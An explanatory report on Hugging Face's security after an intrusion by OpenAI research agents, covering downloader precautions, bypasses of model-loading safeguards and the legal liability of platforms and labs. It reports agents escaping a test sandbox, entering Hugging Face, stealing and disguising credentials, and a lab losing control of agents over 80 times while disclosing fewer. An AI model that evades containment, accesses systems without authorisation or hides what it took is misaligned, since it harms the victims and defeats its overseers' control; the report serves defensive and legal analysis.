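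Hugging Face replaced all the keys and tokens in its infrastructure, including those on clusters that the agents had never entered. This was reasonable, because the agents had disguised what they took, and the first search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. If the credentials had expired after an hour, many would have stopped working before anyone finished searching. Hugging Face has since moved more of its programs to temporary credentials, and it shut down the shared connector to rebuild it.

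Short token lifetimes do not help when an attacker steals the key that signs new tokens, as happened here. The platform has to keep that key in a separate system that issues tokens to workers but does not let them read the key. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends temporary credentials and isolating whatever executes code, and notes that this advice is older than the incident. Hugging Face could also make its users' access tokens expire unless they choose otherwise. This would annoy people whose software stops working, but a token forgotten in a public dataset would eventually become harmless.

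Hugging Face's alerts now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company also learned that it needs an AI model on its own machines for investigations. When its staff submitted the attack logs to commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, locally, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

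OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research environment and stopped using the model responsible for most of the attack. It has expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and expects staff to pause an experiment if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the alerts on 27 June and 5 July also reached people in time, and the intrusion still happened.

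These changes restrain only OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face still accepts datasets from anyone with an email address. In September it added a note to a public file on its site, telling AI agents that CyberGym is available on GitHub and that they don't need to hack Hugging Face to get it.

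## What downloaders check, and the defaults they inherit

Hugging Face can isolate its own machines, but it cannot control the laptop where a reporter opens a downloaded model. The reporter can take precautions that would have stopped several of the 2026 attacks. Without them, the reporter's protection depends on the defaults chosen by the developers of the loading software.

### What a careful downloader can do

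Suppose the newspaper wants to try a new version of the Welsh transcription model from an account it doesn't know. A careful member of staff could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a safetensors file and leave remote code switched off. This would have stopped the fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency, because they needed permission to run remote code.
2. Note the commit hash and download exactly that version. Hugging Face's download tool also has a dry-run option, which shows what it would download.
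3. Check the signature, if the uploader provided one, against the identity of the expected signer.
4. Load the model for the first time in an isolated environment that holds no passwords and cannot reach the internet.
5. Save the checked files in the newspaper's own store, and have all its software load the model from there.

Isolation is the most valuable of these steps because it limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. The program in the fake Privacy Filter had to fetch commands from a web page and then find saved passwords, and it could have done neither on an isolated machine. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* recommends loading models in isolation regardless of which safety settings are on. However, an isolated test run can miss malicious code that is written to activate later.

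An internal copy protects the newspaper if a stranger takes over the uploader's old account name. But Hugging Face cannot remove a bad file from the newspaper's own storage, so someone at the newspaper has to watch for warnings about the models it has kept.

### Hobbyists, companies and cloud catalogues

A hobbyist can choose safetensors files, leave remote code off and keep the loading library up to date, all of which take minutes. For a model from a stranger, they can use an online notebook such as Kaggle's, which runs on Google's machines and keeps the file off their laptop. Hobbyists shouldn't be expected to read a repository's Python files, since many could not tell malicious code from badly written code.

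A company can take all five steps, and needs to do so only once per model. If the checks took two hours and 40 reporters then used the model, that would be three minutes of checking per reporter. The company should also keep a list of which models it runs and where, so that it can act on warnings about them. These precautions protect more than the company's own files. A newspaper's computers, for example, hold recordings of people who had no say in which software it installed.

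A cloud company that offers models in a catalogue should do everything an ordinary company does, and should also rescan its copies and withdraw them when somebody reports a problem, because one check protects all its customers. The company can also refuse remote code. Siddiq and colleagues found developers complaining that managed services such as Amazon's SageMaker restrict it, which shows that the restriction is feasible, although it made some models hard to deploy. If a cloud company took these steps, customers could reasonably rely on the catalogue to keep out malicious code, but they would still have to judge whether a model was accurate enough for their purpose.

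### What developers' code shows

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They found 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects, covering 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1 per cent). People had also built 419 other models from flagged ones, and 1,239 Spaces referred to at least one flagged model.

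A flag does not mean a model is malicious. The flagged model with the most mentions is a tiny one Hugging Face made to test its own software. Apart from test models, the most used is a classifier from the account lxyuan, which judges whether text is positive or negative and has more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because it includes a pickle-based file. Nguyen and colleagues at one point repeat the scanner's description of "confirmed malicious artifacts", but they don't describe the classifier doing anything harmful, and they present their counts as possible exposure, not attacks.

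The flag still matters because someone who stole lxyuan's access token could replace the pickle file with a malicious one, and projects that always fetch the latest version would open it. The weakness also spreads when people adapt the model. Of 24 models built from it, only four had moved to safetensors.

Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test code, for recurring patterns in what each program did with a flagged model's name. None of the patterns included a hash check, a signature check or any other test of where the model came from. When programs did check something before loading a model, it was usually something practical, such as whether the computer already had a copy.

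This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon in code, but it does not prove that nobody makes them. The researchers kept only the most frequent patterns for each toolkit, so a precaution that only a handful of projects took would not have appeared. They also removed most text values from the code before comparing it, so a line that pinned a model to an exact commit hash would probably have looked the same as one that did not. A company that tests models on an isolated machine may also leave no trace of this in its code.

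Ordinary software has tools that make up for developers' inattention. GitHub's Dependabot, for example, warns a project's owners when a package they use has a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. A developer who added the classifier to a program years ago and has not visited the classifier's page since may never learn that Protect AI flagged it.

### Loading modes advertised as secure

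In a study released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Digregorio and colleagues compared how five popular toolkits save and load models. Each toolkit offers a safer option, but every option has a drawback.

| Toolkit | More protective option | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | Safe mode | The researchers found three ways round it |
| PyTorch | Weights-only loading | The user must get the model's program separately |
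| scikit-learn | Skops or ONNX format | Skops had three flaws, and ONNX cannot store every model |
| TensorFlow | Checkpoints, which hold only weights | The user must get the model's program separately |
| XGBoost | JSON file | It omits some settings needed to resume training |

Keras's safe mode and Skops are the most ambitious, because they are meant to restore a whole model securely in one step. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in these two, each of which let a malicious file run code. Besides the Keras files that misused ordinary functions, they found that Keras ignored safe mode for files in its older format and showed no error, so users who had turned it on were unprotected. Google's security team declined to treat this as a flaw, replying that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" and that the name might be a poor one. Keras's developers then fixed the problem.

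Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as a safer way to share scikit-learn models. Skops lists the untrusted parts of a file and opens the file only after the user approves them. The researchers built a file that gave an attacker access to functions that can run any program, while the list showed something as harmless as a whole number. Even a careful user would have had no reason to refuse it. Skops's developers have since fixed this and the other two flaws. The two test attacks that Hugging Face wrongly labelled "Safe" were Skops files, so at the time the company was promoting a format that its own site could not check.

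Of the five platforms compared, only Hugging Face had documented scanning. Kaggle (which has absorbed TensorFlow Hub) and Keras Hub documented none. PyTorch Hub runs loading code directly from GitHub projects without scanning it, although Siddiq and colleagues note that it can prompt users to confirm first and that its documentation includes the warning that "models are programs".

Digregorio and colleagues' survey also tested how people react to these settings. They recruited 62 people through social media and direct contact, and kept only the 53 who had shared or loaded models. They did not tell participants that the survey was about security. Each participant rated how comfortable they would feel running four short pieces of code.

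| Setting in the code | Average comfort out of 10 | People worried about code execution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 |

A malicious file can run arbitrary code when a user turns off "safe mode" in Keras or "weights only" in PyTorch, yet 44 people worried about this with Keras and only 28 with PyTorch. The names probably explain part of the difference, since turning off "safe mode" sounds reckless, while turning off "weights only" sounds like a technical preference.

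People were right to feel better with safe mode on, since it blocks some attacks. But eight participants still worried about malicious code, and four of them were security specialists. Of the 44 participants from other fields, 40 were not worried, even though the researchers had already broken safe mode three times. The sample is too small and self-selected to give reliable percentages for everyone who loads models, but the change within the same group is large.

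### Defaults as a form of responsibility

Many people never change these settings, so whoever chooses the default decides how they load models. PyTorch's loading function used to open pickle files without restrictions unless the user asked for weights-only mode, but recent versions use that mode unless the user turns it off. A line of code copied from an old tutorial can therefore be dangerous in an old version of PyTorch and much safer in a recent one. By changing the default, PyTorch's developers protected people who had never heard of pickle, but some older files now cause errors when people load them.

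This also makes some of Nguyen and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They identified 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to the model's flaw, and judged 553 of them unprotected. In 261 of these, the developer had "omitted or disabled" an available safeguard. Developers who omitted a safeguard, rather than disabling it, may only have accepted the default, which can be the safe setting. For example, the 553 include 16 programs that load Keras models without specifying safe mode, which is on by default according to Keras's documentation. The figures are better evidence of what developers wrote than of which protections were active when the programs ran.

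A better default also helps only people who update their software. Digregorio and colleagues found that versions of Keras from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer versions, including those with important security fixes.

Hugging Face's record on defaults is mixed. Its Datasets library skips checksums unless the user asks for them, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A checksum would reveal that a file had changed or arrived damaged, but Hugging Face leaves this check off by default to save time.

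The `trust_remote_code` switch, which permits remote code to run, is off by default in both Transformers and Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where developers had turned it on for a flagged model. It is fair to hold those developers partly responsible for what the code does, because they had to turn the switch on themselves. It would be unfair to hold someone responsible who left it off, provided that the switch works.

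### Flaws in Hugging Face's own libraries

In 2026 researchers found several ways to bypass the switch. The most widespread was in Transformers, where a setting in a model's configuration file could make the library fetch and run code from a different repository, even when the user had not allowed remote code. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) points out that the attack worked against organisations that had followed Hugging Face's own security advice. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security, which found the flaw, told the site that organisations had spent years building policies around that switch.

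Hugging Face introduced the flaw on 29 August 2025 while reorganising its code. Pluto Security reported it on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face quickly released a fix, on 4 March. But in the release notes it mentioned "a security vulnerability" only in passing, among routine fixes, and did not say how serious it was. The public record of the flaw appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. By then, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly installations.

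Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix, but this greatly overstates the danger because the attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called kernels. That package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1 per cent as many. Pluto Security argues that the requirement "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", because the package is common on powerful servers that hold valuable passwords, but it probably did both. The company demonstrated the attack itself and gives no example of a real victim.

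Users who looked up the flaw also found conflicting accounts of which versions it affected. *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, whereas Pluto Security says the flaw began with 4.56.0. Updating to 5.3.0 was the right response in either case.

The flaws in Diffusers arose because the library checked a repository for remote code in one step and loaded the files in a later one (Zaban and Shani, 2026, *FaceHugger*). An attacker who could make code appear only in the later step would get past the check. One method was to change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two downloads. This would be very unlikely to work against one chosen person, but an attacker who controlled a popular model could repeat the change until it caught some downloaders in that gap.

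Zaban and Shani reported two of the flaws on 19 March 2026. Hugging Face fixed them on 30 April, according to Zaban and Shani, or on 1 May, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. The fix moved the check to the point where the library loads the code, so the library now checks the code it is about to run.

Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers that affects people who allow remote code. In some cases, the library can run a newer version of the code than the one it first read. It prints a warning that the file has changed and suggests pinning a version, but runs the new code anyway. A user who had carefully read the old code could be running different code before they had time to act on the warning.

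The LightGlue flaw, which let a downloaded file override the user's refusal of remote code, became public on 3 June, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026). The public record of the kernels flaw had appeared ten days earlier. Other companies' safeguards have failed in similar ways. Pluto Security recounts that in April 2025 a flaw in PyTorch let a malicious file run code even in weights-only mode. Security teams have since had good reason not to rely on a single setting in any library.

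### When the platform also writes the loading software

Hugging Face cannot reasonably disclaim responsibility for flaws in Transformers or Diffusers, as a platform that only stored files could for a flaw in somebody else's loading library. It decides what the switch does, how to word the warning and when to release a fix, and it also hosts the files that an attacker would use.

This combination means Hugging Face could show the warnings from its model pages in its download software too, which neither an ordinary platform nor an ordinary software maker could do alone. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this, and found that programs built with Keras, TensorFlow and several other toolkits fetch models through Hugging Face's download functions. One change to those functions would protect many people who don't use third-party security tools and have never opened the model's page.

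Warning developers about every download of the 16,977 flagged models would cause false alarms. They would see a warning whenever they used Hugging Face's own test model, and would soon ignore all of them. Hugging Face could start with files that a person has confirmed to be malicious. Its libraries could refuse to load those files, including copies already saved on a user's computer, which removing the repository does not block. The libraries could also display a notice when the installed version has a serious known flaw. Such a notice might have reached some of the people who were still installing vulnerable versions of Transformers in May, long before they read a security bulletin.

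Hugging Face had asked people to rely on the safety switch, so it owed them a clear warning once it knew that the switch had failed. It should not be punished for every flaw in the libraries it gives away, because all large programs have flaws and punishment could discourage companies from sharing useful software. It also repaired the kernels flaw in ten days, by Pluto Security's count. But these points don't excuse the lack of a plain warning, which takes very little effort to give.

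### Whether downloaders accept the risk

People who knowingly take a risk usually have a weaker complaint when it goes badly, like an ice hockey spectator who sits close to the rink and is hit by a puck. One could argue that the same applies to downloaders, because they were warned, could have checked the file, and chose to use it. Hugging Face takes this view in its contract, which states that downloaders use files at their own risk.

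Some downloaders have had a clear warning. When Diffusers detects remote code, it stops, names and links to the file, and explains that the user must give permission before the code will run. A developer who then gives permission without looking has little excuse. However, Siddiq and colleagues studied about 600 developer discussions and found that many people thought the permission only let the library read descriptive information about the model. The word "code" in the setting's name should have made them suspicious, but a warning is weaker evidence of consent when many readers misunderstand it.

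The warning also has to describe the risk that caused the harm. People who left remote code off in Transformers knew that strangers' models could be dangerous and used the protection that Hugging Face offered, but nobody had told them that it did not work. Someone who accepts a known danger does not also accept a defect in the protection that only its provider knows about.

Whether downloaders could have checked a model depends on who they are and what the attacker did. A company can load a model in isolation, which would have limited the damage from all the library flaws described here. A student can avoid pickle but probably cannot review a new model's Python files. In some cases, checking would have misled even an expert. The Skops approval list could show a harmless item in place of a dangerous one, and someone who read a repository's code before loading it with Diffusers might have received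 different code a moment later.

The claim that downloaders chose the risk is strongest when they picked the model themselves and had an alternative. The newspaper could wait for a safetensors version of the transcription model, or use a different one. If a model has a new design that needs its uploader's code, the only alternative may be to do without it, but that is still a choice, and a newspaper can usually wait. The claim is much weaker for people who receive a model inside other software. Nguyen and colleagues found 185 software packages from projects that mention flagged models. Most were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Someone who installs one may not know that it includes a model.

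The argument is therefore strongest against a company whose engineer allows remote code from an unknown account to run on a machine that stores many passwords. The company had a clear warning, could have isolated the model and had time to choose another. The argument fails against a user who refused remote code but whose library ran it anyway. Most downloaders fall somewhere between these cases, and how much risk they accepted depends on what the software showed them.

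Even in the company's case, accepting a risk does not excuse the person who planted the malicious code. And a downloader can accept a risk only for themselves, not for a confidential source whose recording is on the same computer.

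## What the law requires of platforms, uploaders and companies that use their models

The confidential source whose recording has leaked never agreed to Hugging Face's terms, so the source's claim depends on general law. That law differs between the European Union and the United States, and courts in both have hardly begun to apply it to model platforms.

Four European Union laws matter most. The Digital Services Act (2022) covers online platforms and other hosts, and the Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers the security of software and connected devices. The NIS2 Directive sets security duties for companies in important sectors, and the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products.

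| Law | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Since 17 February 2024 |
| NIS2 Directive | Through national laws, due by 17 October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### Host immunity in the European Union

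Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a company that stores files for its users is not liable for illegal ones it doesn't know about. Once it finds out, it keeps this protection only if it quickly removes the file or blocks access to it. In a claim for damages, the host also loses protection if it knew facts that made the illegality obvious. For example, a host whose support team has read ten complaints about stolen passwords risks losing this protection if it doesn't act, even if none of the complaints mentions malware.

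The European Union defines illegal content broadly, as information "irrespective of its form" that is illegal or relates to illegal activity. A model that steals passwords should qualify, because a 2013 directive requires member countries to criminalize intentionally distributing programs designed for breaking into computers. A student's carelessly made pickle file is not illegal merely because somebody could exploit it, so a complaint about it would not threaten the platform's protection.

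Being an American company does not exempt Hugging Face from these rules. Keller and Barata note in *Digital Services Act (DSA)* that the act asserts significant jurisdiction over companies based outside the EU. It applies if a company has a substantial connection to the EU, such as an office or many users there.

Article 16 requires every host to let anyone report a file. The notice should explain why the file is illegal, give its exact web address and usually identify the sender. The host must decide carefully and without undue delay, and tell the sender the result. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Düzgün's report on the five GGUF repositories, which identified the files and the hidden program, would probably pass this test if someone submitted it as a notice.

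Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act prevents governments from requiring hosts to search everything they store for illegal content. A rule that every large platform must scan every upload for malware might therefore need new EU legislation. Courts can still issue narrower orders. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice allowed a national court to order Facebook to remove posts identical to one already found illegal. By the same reasoning, a court could probably order Ollama to block every file with the same hash as a known malicious model.

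Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it searches for illegal files voluntarily and in good faith. This partly addresses the worry that platforms will stop scanning to avoid liability. But if a search finds an illegal file, the host may then count as knowing about it. If Hugging Face labels a file "unsafe" and leaves it online, a victim could argue that the company knew enough to act. Hugging Face could reply that the label is closer to a suspicion than to knowledge because it often marks harmless files, as Qin and colleagues found. No court appears to have decided this question.

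The immunity covers liability for what users store. It would not obviously cover a claim that Hugging Face's own workers opened a dataset and exposed another customer's private files, because that claim concerns the company's security.

### A model as content and as a tool

Host immunity works best when a person can tell whether a file is illegal by looking at it. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to judge because they contain content and are also tools.

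A model contains content when it memorises its training data. Gorwa and Veale cite research showing that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. If a simple prompt retrieves an illegal image or a private record, they argue, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of that image or record. But the platform cannot find such content by inspecting the model's weights, and usually cannot delete it alone even if somebody reports it. The platform may therefore have to remove the whole model, including all its lawful uses.

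A model may cause no harm until someone uses it. The same voice-cloning model can help a patient who can no longer speak or a fraudster imitating a bank manager, so it isn't useful for the platform to ask whether the file itself is illegal.

Legislators can avoid this difficulty by prohibiting a tool directly. Gorwa and Veale point out that British law on indecent images of children covers data that someone can convert into such an image, and they believe that some image generators would qualify. California has taken a similar approach to guns, with statutes that specifically cover computer code for 3D-printing firearms. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the state's Attorney General used those statutes to sue people who shared such code.

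A model trained to leave weaknesses in the login pages it writes is much harder to judge than malicious code, because it contains no forbidden content and proving that its maker intended the weaknesses might take weeks of testing. Hugging Face would probably keep its immunity after an ordinary complaint about such a model, since the illegality would not be apparent.

Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2023 that model platforms existed in "a sort of regulatory vacuum". The EU has since adopted rules on software security, but they mostly apply to companies that make and sell software.

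### Who counts as a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to design products securely and fix flaws during a support period. It applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and the European Union specifies that "the sole act of hosting" software on an open repository does not count as supplying it. Hosting a model therefore does not by itself make Hugging Face responsible for it under the act. A cloud company that sells copies of a model, however, may have duties under the act as a distributor.

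The university group that shares its Welsh model for free is also outside the act. An uploader who intends to make money from a model is probably a manufacturer with the full set of duties, as GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024) explains for open-source software in general. The money can be indirect, such as paid support that earns more than it costs, or donations that exceed the project's costs when the developer is seeking a profit.

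A model may not count as software under the Cyber Resilience Act. In *The Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations for open source software*, the law firm BCLP quotes the act's definition of software as the part of an electronic system that "consists of computer code". Python files in a repository clearly fit, but a safetensors file holds only numbers, so an uploader could argue that it is data. That argument would be weaker for a finished product, in which the numbers and the program work together.

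The act creates a category for open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws. Authorities cannot fine stewards, but they can fine a manufacturer that breaks the main security requirements up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

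Hugging Face could be either for Transformers, its free library for loading models. It sells hosting and computing to people who use the library, and the act's introduction treats "providing a software platform through which the manufacturer monetises other services" as a possible sign of commercial activity. Hugging Face could cite another passage, under which a free component that other manufacturers build into their products counts as supplied only if its original maker monetises that component. Both readings are reasonable, and no court has chosen between them.

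The answer would affect how Hugging Face handles flaws like the one in March 2026, when it released a fix for Transformers without saying how serious the problem was. From December 2027, a manufacturer that releases a security fix will generally have to publish a description of the flaw, including its severity. A steward's duties are much less specific.

The act will also require companies that build free models into their products to exercise due diligence over each component, even one that was never sold. The European Union suggests checking a component's update history, searching databases of known flaws or running extra security tests. Flaw databases are of little use for finding malicious models, so companies will often need to run tests. Nguyen and colleagues' findings suggest that companies commonly load models without checking them. Those that do will have to change this practice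 before they can lawfully sell such products in the EU.

### Strict liability and its open-source exception

The revised Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, although a court can presume these in some technically difficult cases. The directive expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract, and it remains liable even if a criminal exploited the defect.

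Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. This division is sensible because the company chose the component, earns money from it and can buy insurance. The exemption may not cover a business that gives away a model to attract paying customers. It also may not cover a model whose licence forbids some uses, since the EU's definition of open source requires that people can freely use and modify the software.

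The directive does little for victims of data theft. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used only for work. It does not cover the copying of data. If a malicious model deleted a family's photographs, they could claim the cost of restoring them, but they would have to rely on data protection law if it published the photographs.

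### Whether NIS2 reaches a model platform

NIS2 requires companies to manage the security of their own systems, so it fits the failures at Hugging Face in July 2026 better than the product laws do. According to the European Union, NIS2 covers cloud computing services run by medium-sized or larger companies. Hugging Face rents out computers for running models and applications, which looks like cloud computing. It is less clear whether NIS2 covers the free public repository, because a file-sharing site is not necessarily a cloud service.

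If NIS2 applies, the company must take proportionate measures in areas such as access control and supplier security, and must report serious incidents. A regulator could ask why one credential gave administrator access across several clusters, even if no customer had sued. NIS2 doesn't itself give a downloader a right to compensation, but a breach of it could support a claim under national law. No court appears to have decided whether it covers model platforms.

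### Section 230 in the United States

American law gives platforms broader immunity for what their users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the European rule, it generally still protects a service that knows about the content. If Hugging Face had left Mir2k's models online for a month after Düzgün's report, it could have lost its immunity in Europe but kept it in the United States.

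In *Green v. America Online* (2003), one federal appeals court held that malicious code counts as information under Section 230. A man had sued AOL, alleging that someone in a chat room sent him a program that disrupted his computer. The court rejected his argument that Section 230 covers only communications such as text and images, and AOL won. The same reasoning would seem to cover a malicious model, but other courts don't have to follow it.

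Section 230 doesn't protect a company from claims about its own statements, such as a "safe" label that Hugging Face itself gives a pickle file. When Hugging Face displays a result from Protect AI or JFrog, it could argue that another company provided the information. A victim might answer that Hugging Face chose the scanner and designed the page, but courts often treat the presentation of other people's content as part of publishing, which Section 230 protects.

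Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what they recommend. This matters because the fake Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. In 2024, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. The appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states took the opposite view in a 2025 case against Facebook's owner. Users who accepted Hugging Face's terms have to sue in New York, where the federal appeals court sided with Facebook on a similar question in 2019.

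The immunity is weakest where Hugging Face runs files or writes software itself. The owner of a private dataset that leaked in July could argue that the company failed to secure its machines, a claim that has little to do with publishing. A flaw in Transformers is a flaw in Hugging Face's own product. No court appears to have applied Section 230 to either situation on a model platform. Without immunity, the victim would still need a valid claim.

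### Negligence and the cost of a check

That claim would usually be for negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. American courts are reluctant to make one party protect another from criminals unless the two have a special relationship. A customer who pays Hugging Face to keep files private has a better argument for such a relationship than a stranger whose recording was on a downloader's laptop. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and courts disagree about how those limits apply to stolen data.

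A company that used a malicious model might defend itself by showing that hardly anyone checks models. A similar defence failed in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

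Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later proposed a formula for deciding which precautions are reasonable. A defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a company could check a model in two hours at $100 an hour, so B is $200, and the check would reliably find malicious code. By Ali and Case's count, about one in 2,560 recent uploads to Hugging Face was malicious. If the company picked a model at random from those uploads, the check would be worthwhile whenever the likely loss from a malicious model exceeded about $512,000. Counting only the two models they described as real-world malware raises the threshold to $10.5 million.

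A court would look at the particular model a company chose, since companies don't choose models at random. A model that needs permission to run remote code and comes from a week-old account is far more suspicious than a safetensors file from a well-known laboratory. The size of the loss also depends on where the company runs the model. If the machine holds thousands of customers' passwords, even the higher threshold may not excuse skipping a two-hour check.

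### Computer crime and the problem of intent

An uploader who deliberately plants code to steal passwords is the easiest party to prosecute, if the police can find them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It also lets victims sue, though they usually need losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The act rules out civil suits for negligent software design, so a victim could not use it to sue Hugging Face over a careless mistake in its Transformers library.

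The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under this act over the July intrusion. He compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, a program that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released in 1988. The worm copied itself between computers, spread much faster than Morris expected and disabled many machines. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access the computers but not that he intended to damage them.

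That ruling only partly supports Schneier's argument. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, so he intended the access even though he misjudged the result. OpenAI told its agents to solve a hacking test in what was supposed to be an isolated environment, and there is no public evidence that any employee wanted them to enter Hugging Face. A reader who replied to Schneier thought OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which the act might not cover.

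In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest that recklessness could be enough. They point to a part of the act that covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and left a route to the internet, so a prosecutor could argue that it ignored a known risk. But in that provision recklessness applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and the lawyers don't explain who at OpenAI intended it.

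They also cite a 2021 case in which a court let a car owner sue Porsche over a software update that caused unintended damage. But Porsche chose to send the update to its customers' cars, while OpenAI did not choose to send its agents to Hugging Face.

A prosecutor could try to solve this problem by attributing the agents' intentions to OpenAI. Courts do this with companies and their employees, but an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person. Cohen and colleagues report that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion. A prosecutor could also argue that after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, OpenAI's staff knew their agents would probably break into other systems. The alerts would be strong evidence of recklessness, but knowing that something is likely is different from intending it.

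Anthropic's position would be easier to defend. It disclosed in July that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests because a configuration mistake left the tests connected to the internet. Such a mistake may be negligent, but it is further from recklessness, which requires knowingly disregarding a risk.

In June, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. An executive order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but not the act's requirement of intent. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His view doesn't rule out a prosecution, because the offence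 requires intentional access but not malice, and prosecutors don't need the victim's consent.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that the next company in this position will find it harder to claim the harm was unforeseeable. This is probably right for negligence and recklessness. But foreseeable harm would not prove that the company intended the access, so Congress would have to amend the act to cover companies that lose control of their agents through recklessness alone.

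### California's suit against OpenAI

California avoided the problem of intent by suing under other laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares.

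Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

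The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. Counted that way, a million misled Californians would bring the maximum to $5 billion, although a judge could set a much lower figure.

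In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also said that OpenAI has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. These are good reasons for a court to consider what OpenAI has already fixed before it issues orders. The argument that other laboratories have the same problem is a weaker defence, since a similar one failed for the owner of the tugs.

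The nuisance claim may be harder to win than the claim about misleading statements, because OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with a right shared by the public. California argues that the danger continues, because similar agents could attack any system connected to the internet. It cites attacks discovered later on other targets, including foreign government databases with health information. The court has not ruled on either claim.

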